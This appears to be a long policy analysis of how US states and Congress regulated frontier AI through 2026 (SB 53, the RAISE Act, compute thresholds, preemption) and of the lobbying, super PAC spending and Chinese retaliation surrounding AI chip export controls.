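| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

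At first, SB 53 also required outside audits, starting in 2030. Wiener removed them in the final weeks, when he also added the revenue test. It is harder to say who was responsible than with SB 1047, because Newsom's office and several companies were all negotiating the text.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, but asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law is much narrower than that request and lets companies follow an approved federal standard only for incident reports. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction. Andreessen Horowitz praised its treatment of start-ups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. Google and xAI took no prominent public position.

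Opposition to SB 53 was weaker partly because the law required less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, had promised to publish safety frameworks. For companies that had kept the promise, SB 53 mainly made it harder to stop publishing them. Anthropic also had a competitive reason to support the law, since it would bind rivals that might otherwise publish less.

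### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. This version was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute.

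Trade associations urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or change the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also criticised it publicly, saying large fines for technical mistakes could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, replied that the spending test already protected smaller companies. Bores later ran for Congress, and a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and others spent heavily against him.

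Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. News reports at the time said she had first proposed replacing most of the text with California's. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the penalties by 90 per cent and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the resulting definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

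New York kept a few requirements that California lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the largest must register with a new state office. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when Hochul signed it. Bot Mutiny points out that the incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so outsiders may learn little from them.

By October 2026 Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law too, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI is a conservative think tank usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

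### Does a compute threshold spare small developers?

Supporters usually promise that thresholds won't harm start-ups. At $2 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and one of 10^25 about $14 million. The table applies those prices to two imaginary start-ups and two real models.

| Case | Training FLOP | EU upper tier | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
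| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed in | Below the threshold |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Not presumed in | Below the threshold |
| Start-up that spends $50 million on one model | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed in | Below the threshold |
| Start-up that spends $200 million and has little revenue | 1.4 × 10^26 | Presumed in | Covered, with lighter duties |

The promise therefore holds up fairly well in the American states and less well in Europe. A company that can spend $50 million on one training run isn't small in the usual sense, but it could easily have fewer than 100 employees. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a run at 10^25 operations would cost only $3.5 million after four years.

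Falling prices affect the money tests differently. Under SB 1047's cost test, if prices had halved, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $70 million, and the bill would have covered only runs that reached 1.4 × 10^26. The compute threshold would have risen as prices fell, which would have protected start-ups but also exempted more powerful models every year.

Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but a poor measure of whether it might cause a disaster. A revenue test exempts young companies that earn little, however much they spend. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 operations, California's law would not require it to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed the law's threshold.

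Start-ups worried more about fine-tuning than about training, because far more of them fine-tune models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, costing around $17 million, which hardly any ordinary customer would spend.

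DeepSeek V3 illustrates the standard objection that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A capability test would avoid this problem, but developers can't know for certain what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and companies can dispute the test results for months. Developers can at least estimate compute before they pay for training.

Much of the argument over the metric arises because each alternative to compute would move the burden to someone else. Regulating uses would shift it from OpenAI to its customers. A revenue test would exempt Andreessen Horowitz's start-ups, and a higher compute threshold would have helped Mistral. Companies are usually right that compute is a crude proxy, but they rarely suggest a replacement that would regulate them more strictly.

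### The campaign to override state laws

Companies that lose in state capitals can ask Congress to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a federal framework that would relieve developers of state AI rules. That May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it.

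The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected along with Democrats, partly because the ban would have blocked state laws on child safety and deepfakes that were unrelated to frontier models. Because the ban was so broad, it drew far more opposition than a narrow bill against compute thresholds would have.

A second attempt to block state AI laws failed when negotiators left preemption out of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. Trump responded that December with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so its effect depends on judges and on how much the states need the money. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* describes Colorado as the test case, but Colorado's law does not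 use a compute threshold.

The industry's main argument is that developers can't follow 50 different sets of rules. This is a serious concern for AI as a whole, but it is less convincing for frontier models because New York amended its law to use the same compute threshold and revenue test as California. The remaining differences, such as whether developers have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, are a nuisance, but a company with $500 million in revenue can manage them by following the stricter rule.

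In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require audits of the leading labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which made it stricter on audits than SB 53. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

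The bipartisan draft pleased few people outside the industry. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States would have given up their laws immediately, while the value of the audits would have depended on an administration that had spent the previous year fighting AI regulation.

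Congress had still not passed preemption by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had contested every federal attempt since the previous December. The Democrats' midterm victory made the campaign for preemption harder, especially as voters' concerns about AI and data centres contributed to that victory, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. A Democratic Congress could still trade preemption for stronger federal rules, but companies would probably have to offer more than they did in June.

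On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The largest developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

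## Which think tanks, advocacy groups and campaign funds compete over chip policy?

Few congressional offices employ anyone who knows AI chips in detail, so most rely on think tanks and advocacy groups for expertise. Most of the groups that have taken sides on chip bills since 2025 want tighter controls. Some fear China, others fear AI itself, and a few mainly want American industry to grow faster. The sceptics usually object to a particular bill but accept some limits on sales to China.

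| Group | What it is | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) authors | Security think tank | Against H200 sales to China | Buyers could pass the chips to China's military |
| Institute for Progress | Pro-growth think tank | For location verification | Officials need to know which chips to investigate |
| IAPS | AI policy research group | For tracking and for controls on rented chips | Smuggling and remote access weaken the existing rules |
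| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying arm of an AI safety non-profit | For the Chip Security Act | Smuggled chips help China's military |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI safety advocacy group | For the GAIN AI and Remote Access Security acts | American buyers should come before Chinese ones |
| American Compass | Economic nationalist think tank | For the three chip bills of 2026 | The United States must dominate chipmaking |
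| Heritage Action | Conservative lobbying group | Same | Same |
| FDD Action | Lobbying arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies | For the Chip Security Act | China gets chips through smugglers |
| A CSIS author | Trade lawyer at a security think tank | Against the GAIN AI Act | It protects American buyers more than security |
| A Brookings commentary | General policy think tank | Against the GAIN AI Act | It would lower the price of American chips |
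| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) | Technology think tank with corporate donors | Against broad controls | Lost sales mean less research |

The supporters' evidence is less independent than the number of groups suggests, because four of them are linked to the same smuggling estimate. The figure of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 comes from a CNAS report by Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress. The report gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* repeats only the middle figure.

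People at the same institution also disagree. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, warns of "designing out", in which foreign companies remove American technology from their products until US export law no longer applies. But Gregory Allen, also at CSIS, has defended chip controls since 2022 and called for better enforcement.

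The Brookings commentary argued that Congress should worry more about electricity, since China is building energy projects much faster. This is a good reason to build power stations but a poor argument against chip limits, because if China will soon have plenty of power, chips are the input it lacks.

ITIF estimated in November 2025 that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if they could sell no chips to China, and would cut their research by about a quarter. The estimate covers all chips, including those for phones and cars, so it is of little use for judging a limit on AI chips alone. Nvidia's revenue grew by 65 per cent in a year when Washington and Beijing kept most of its AI chips out of China.

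### Safety advocates and China hawks

On 27 August 2026, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise. The three right-leaning groups wanted the final defence bill to include the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security acts. They called American dominance in AI chips essential to national and economic security, and described letting adversaries buy the chips and tools as "dangerous and shortsighted" (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

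It made sense for Heritage Action to send its letter to House leaders, who could have become the main obstacle because the Senate's manager's amendment already contained the bills. White House officials had also lobbied Scalise against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. A letter from the group makes it easier for a Republican to disagree with the White House on chips without looking like an ally of Elizabeth Warren. It's impossible to say how much this letter mattered, since support for the bills was already growing.

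The Center for AI Safety also supports the same bills. It is best known for organising a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, but its Action Fund's case for the Chip Security Act is almost entirely about hostile states. The Action Fund cites Chinese hypersonic-missile simulations, the surveillance of Uyghurs and American chips in Russian weapons. It also notes that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity to China's 15 per cent, and wants American companies to use that lead to spread AI through the economy.

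Those are arguments for winning a race that many safety advocates would rather slow down. The Action Fund may be choosing reasons that appeal to a Republican Congress, but someone who fears AI can also sincerely want a large American lead, because a lab two years ahead of its rival has more time for safety tests than one a month ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety's director Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, combined the two concerns, proposing that governments track AI chips much as they track uranium and plutonium, to keep the chips from rival states and terrorists.

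Hawks and safety advocates disagree about what to do with an American lead in AI. Anthropic (2026), explaining a donation to a safety group, supported tighter chip controls but also wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. A hawk could see blocking an American model as helping China. Many safety advocates would also like an agreement with China, which chip tracking might one day help to verify. Hawks tend to expect China to cheat, and some safety advocates worry that export controls make an agreement less likely.

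None of the three bills forces the coalition to settle these disputes, because the bills restrict exports and don't limit what American labs can train.

### Who pays the experts

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in AI safety. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. It has funded CNAS, the Institute for Progress and the Center for AI Safety, among many others. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers studied chip controls before the government imposed them. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, went from CSET to work in the Biden White House.

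That grant averaged $11 million a year, more than twice what Nvidia disclosed spending on federal lobbying in 2025. The comparison is loose because CSET also studied subjects such as immigration and biotechnology, and it published research, while lobbyists ask for particular votes. But it shows that some of Nvidia's opponents have substantial funding.

Open Philanthropy also paid for the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that critics thought these fellows were steering Congress to focus on remote dangers and to favor licensing rules that would suit the leading labs. Horizon said it did not direct its fellows' work. Two months later, *Politico* reported that the RAND Corporation, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the reporting requirements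 in Biden's AI order. RAND confirmed its staff's involvement and defended their independence.

Critics also point to ties with Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company. Moskovitz has said he moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle to avoid a conflict of interest.

Companies fund fellowships too. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. The same suspicion should apply to both programmes, because a free expert is most valuable to an office that has none of its own, regardless of who pays the salary.

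It is hard to tell whether such money changes anyone's mind, because funders choose people who already agree with them. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbying mostly works by giving sympathetic legislators free labour and information. On that view, Tom Cotton already favoured chip tracking, and philanthropists paid for the research that let his staff answer objections about cost and feasibility.

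Corporate gifts don't always predict a think tank's conclusions either, since the Brookings commentary went against two of its own donors, Amazon and Microsoft.

Donors are hardest to trace at the lobbying groups. Heritage Action, FDD Action, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are all 501(c)(4)s, non-profits that may lobby without publicly naming their donors. Some alliances are unexpected. American Compass, for example, has received grants from the Hewlett Foundation, which mostly supports liberal causes.

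### The charge against Nvidia

Nvidia's critics say it bought access to the president. It gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and that October Jensen Huang said the company had contributed to Trump's new White House ballroom. Trump approved the H200 about six weeks later. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for stricter limits on political money, describes Trump's inaugural fundraising as "an open invitation for corporate bribery".

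The order of events suggests an exchange but doesn't prove one. In April 2025, three months after the inauguration, the government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which cost the company billions. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said he was proud to contribute to the White House ballroom, and the company frames its case on exports as a matter of American leadership. Nvidia blamed its opponents' ideology for the Diffusion Rule, calling the rule a product of "doomer science fiction". Neither side has shown who, if anyone, paid for the influencer posts of January 2026.

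### Two super PAC networks

The AI industry has spent its election money mainly on the fight over rules for AI models, which is separate from chip policy. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported at the network's launch that it would follow David Sacks's approach. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

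| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the parent non-profit, barred from election use |
| Fundraising it claims, non-profits included | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spending on federal races | $37.3 million | About $26 million |
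| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |

The figures for Leading the Future's donors and spending come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White built from federal filings. The Public First total combines spending by its Democratic arm, as reported in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, with spending by its Republican arm, as reported in Citation Needed's *Public First*.

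Leading the Future's main committee disclosed raising $75.1 million, nearly all of it from the two sources in the table. Almost all the money it received in early 2026 came from one gift. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, split equally between Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave their own money, not OpenAI's.

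Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed more than $140 million. That is about $65 million more than the main committee's disclosed total. The difference may include pledges and money for Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First's funding is harder to trace. Its Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including about $15.4 million from Public First Action, the network's parent non-profit. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors either. Anthropic says neither of its two $20 million donations to the non-profit can influence the election of any candidate.

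The condition is probably met in a narrow sense. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so other donors had supplied enough to cover the transfers. But if Anthropic pays for the group's advertising about AI policy, that frees other donors' money for elections. The condition doesn't apply to Anthropic's employees, who gave the network nearly $3.2 million under their own names, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

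Campaign Legal Center has accused the other side of concealment too. In May it complained to the Federal Election Commission that both party arms of Leading the Future had paid suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spent money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The super PACs denied wrongdoing (Bloomberg, 2026).

### The Bores race

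Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The strategy is to defeat one prominent opponent so that other politicians decide the issue isn't worth the risk. Leading the Future chose as its target Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan.

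An early advertisement argued that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to NPR (2026). Later ones attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. NOTUS reported that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the network's main donors.

Public First responded by spending nearly twice as much to support Bores. Two smaller groups, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent about $2.5 million more, according to an early count in Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. Outside spending from all sources passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

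Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the departing congressman, Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its advertisements may not have caused it. Bores's supporters outspent the group by about two to one, and Lasher had local advantages. Early in the race, each network released a poll suggesting its own side was winning, and Transformer reported in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* that it was unclear whether the advertising was having any effect.

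The campaign worked badly as a warning to other politicians. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat went from one supporter of regulation to another. The fight was also expensive for Public First, whose Democratic arm put 81 per cent of its election spending into one losing candidate.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, most of it in primaries. The two networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records, found in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

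Two super PACs in the Leading the Future network spent about $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the most they spent on any close general election. Graham lost by 51.1 per cent to 46.7 to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Montana, Leading the Future spent $590,428 on the Republican Aaron Flint, who also lost.

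Public First did no better in Florida's 25th District. Its Republican arm spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer and about $740,000 opposing another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had backed with about $260,000.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with results by the morning after the election, and the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of them. Those groups had spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners, but the figures combine the two industries. Many of the losers were also Republicans in a good year for Democrats, and might have lost by more without the help. The groups also backed many winners in safe seats, where their money bought goodwill with people who would have been in Congress anyway.

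Chip exports were a minor theme in all this. Public First was the network more interested in them, and its co-founder Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, has called for keeping America's most advanced technology from China. Its Republican arm spent about $274,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, who won by nearly seven points. Ricketts already supported chip limits, so the spending didn't win him over, though it may have helped keep him in office.

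Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future still finished the election with just over $20 million, more than twice what it spent against Bores.

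## How does Chinese retaliation change what chipmakers ask for?

An American chipmaker that wins an export licence in Washington still needs Beijing to let its Chinese customers buy. If the Chinese government punishes or threatens a single company, that company asks Washington for rules that won't provoke Beijing. If it withholds minerals that the whole industry needs, the argument moves from the Commerce Department to the trade negotiators. If it steers Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips and they turn down weak American ones, the seller asks for permission to offer stronger chips.

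### Punishing one company

In May 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them, but never published the flaws. Washington had restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China seven months earlier and then blacklisted Micron's Chinese competitor YMTC, so the review looked a lot like retaliation. Beijing could target Micron with little disruption at home because Samsung and SK hynix sell close substitutes. The *Financial Times* reported that Washington had asked South Korea to discourage the two companies from filling the gap. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, where its business had never recovered.

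In July 2023, two months after the Micron ban, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) warned the Biden administration that new limits would prompt more Chinese retaliation. The SIA wanted any controls to be narrow and coordinated with allies.

China's antitrust case against Nvidia began in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its controls. It concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, which China approved on condition that Nvidia keep supplying the Chinese market on fair terms. In September 2025 the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law, which can bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of a year's sales. The regulator did not explain the violation, but American controls forbid some of the sales that the condition seems to require, so Nvidia may have been unable to satisfy both governments.

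China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let the company sell the H20 again. As Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, officials demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and cited a call by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The summons helped Nvidia's case in Washington because the company could now show that China was already treating the tracking bill as a reason to distrust American chips.

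### Withholding minerals

China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. Manufacturers use gallium in radio and power chips, and germanium in optical fibre. In December 2024 China banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after the Biden administration announced new chip controls.

Rare earths gave Beijing a stronger position. These metals go into the powerful magnets in motors, including the motors that position silicon wafers inside chipmaking machines. China does roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of the processing, according to Kharon (2025), a firm that researches sanctions risks. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs.

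China went much further on 9 October. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before exporting listed magnets, and parts containing them, from one foreign country to another. The rule applied if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of an item's value. A $50,000 motor assembly would need a licence if it contained $50 worth. A finished $200 million lithography machine would need one only if it contained at least $200,000 worth, so spare parts were probably more exposed than whole machines. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, and for AI research with possible military uses.

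The notice followed American practice. Washington had long claimed the power to control foreign goods that contain American technology. Ten days earlier, BIS had announced its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. Their stakes were added together, so the rule would cover a business owned 30 per cent by one blacklisted company and 25 per cent by another. The Chinese notice also used a 50 per cent ownership test, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as mirroring the American one. China had found what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint, as the United States had before it.

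### The truce of 2025

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period.

The evidence linking the two suspensions is unusually direct. Kharon quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that Washington was suspending its rule "in return for the suspension on [China's] rare-earth licensing regime". China's commerce ministry announced both suspensions in one statement. But the formal notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), mentions neither rare earths nor any bargain. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted that Bessent had announced the change in a television interview, although BIS had written the rule.

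A chipmaker with good contacts at Commerce gains little from them if the Treasury is trading away Commerce's rules in exchange for magnets. It may also get relief without lobbying for it. Applied Materials had told investors that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $600 million in revenue in fiscal 2026, and the truce removed that cost.

The truce covered less than the White House suggested. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described China's new general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. But the law firm Pillsbury noted that China had announced no change to its April 2025 licensing rules and still banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages*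 (2026) reported that the April rules were still tightly restricting some exports in May 2026. The White House also said China had promised to end investigations of American chip companies, but it did not name Nvidia or any other company.

The truce also does not show that China can use rare earths to loosen any American rule it chooses. Officials connected the July 2025 reversal on the H20 with Chinese magnets, but Bessent's statement concerned the Affiliates Rule, and no comparable statement ties the December 2025 decision on the H200 to minerals.

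### Xi's visit to Washington

Xi's state visit in September 2026 produced almost nothing on chips. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but did not mention export controls on chips. The two governments extended the truce by only two months and left technology restrictions and rare-earth supplies for the next round, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). American officials were still complaining that rare-earth deliveries fell short.

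Both sides then carried out the extension. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China extended several of its own suspensions for two months on the day the notice was published.

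Commerce's rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, issued the following week, was a harder test. China's suspension of its mineral restrictions was due to expire on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported that Beijing instead extended the suspension to 27 January. It may only have been keeping a promise made in September. Still, the episode weakens the SIA's general warning, because a substantial new chip control did not bring immediate retaliation on minerals.

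The next few weeks may be riskier. If Trump signs the defence bill in late December, limits on chips and chipmaking machines will become law about two weeks before the Affiliates Rule is due to return.

### Steering buyers away

In August 2025, soon after Washington began granting H20 licences, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. By November, according to Reuters, Beijing was requiring new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

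Chinese retaliation changed what Nvidia wanted. On 3 December 2025, days before Trump approved H200 sales to China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington that China would no longer accept degraded chips.

China was also slow to accept the H200. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. In July, China was preparing to admit limited numbers for Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek while continuing its drive for self-reliance, according to Li (2026) in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*.

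ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that those chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

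### Did the controls cost Nvidia the Chinese market?

*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Huang blames the controls. The most detailed figures since then come from the market researcher IDC and cover data-centre AI chips of all kinds. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports those for the first half of 2026. Huawei's 2025 share below is calculated from its shipments.

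| Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls (Huang) | about 95% | not given |
| 2025 (IDC) | 55%, or 2.2 million chips | about 20%, or 812,000 chips |
| First half of 2026 (IDC) | 34%, or 678,000 chips | 28%, or 572,000 chips |

IDC's figure of 34 per cent probably counts cheaper chips as well as advanced ones, which would help explain why it is so much higher than other figures for Nvidia's share. Huang said in October 2025 that the share had fallen to zero, but he was talking about advanced chips. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) puts it at "nearly zero". If Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in China ran at their latest quarterly level of $2.4 billion, 678,000 chips in half a year would average about $7,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia's share of China's new computing power is therefore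 probably well below its share of chips.

The most pessimistic forecast in circulation is that Nvidia's share in China would fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent in 2026. MarketScale credits it to the brokerage Bernstein, by way of Fast Company and the Associated Press, so many readers have seen it third-hand and without its definitions. The forecast doesn't match IDC's count. Its 2025 figure is 15 percentage points lower than IDC's, and its 2026 figure would require China to install about 8.5 million chips that year, given that Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 by June. China installed about 2 million in the first half. Bernstein may have been measuring revenue or computing power, in which case the forecast could still turn out roughly right, but its figures can't be combined with IDC's in one series.

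Huawei has only partly replaced Nvidia in China. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Other Chinese suppliers also grew, but the market as a whole stayed at about its 2025 rate during a worldwide AI boom. That suggests a shortage of chips rather than weak demand, as supporters of the controls would expect if Huawei's factories were limiting supply.

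Nvidia's decline began with American rules, as the industry says. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) describes Beijing's push for domestic chips as following successive waves of American controls, so those controls probably caused some of the Chinese restrictions. But China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and would presumably have favoured its own suppliers eventually.

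The record since August 2025 gives Congress reason to doubt that looser rules would bring the sales back. Nvidia sold very few H20s once Washington allowed them again, and Beijing held up H200 deliveries for seven months. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists China's import approvals, which lobbying in Washington cannot remove, as a cause of Nvidia's decline alongside the American limits.

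### Is the refusal a bargaining tactic?

China has a reason to look uninterested in the chips it is offered if it wants a better offer. The case for selling it American chips rests on keeping it dependent on them, so each sign that it can manage without them makes American officials readier to offer something stronger. The timing is consistent with this, since China turned away the H20 in August 2025 and by December had an offer of a far more powerful chip. But China had also reportedly asked for looser limits on advanced memory, which Huawei needs for its own processors, so it may have hoped for that instead.

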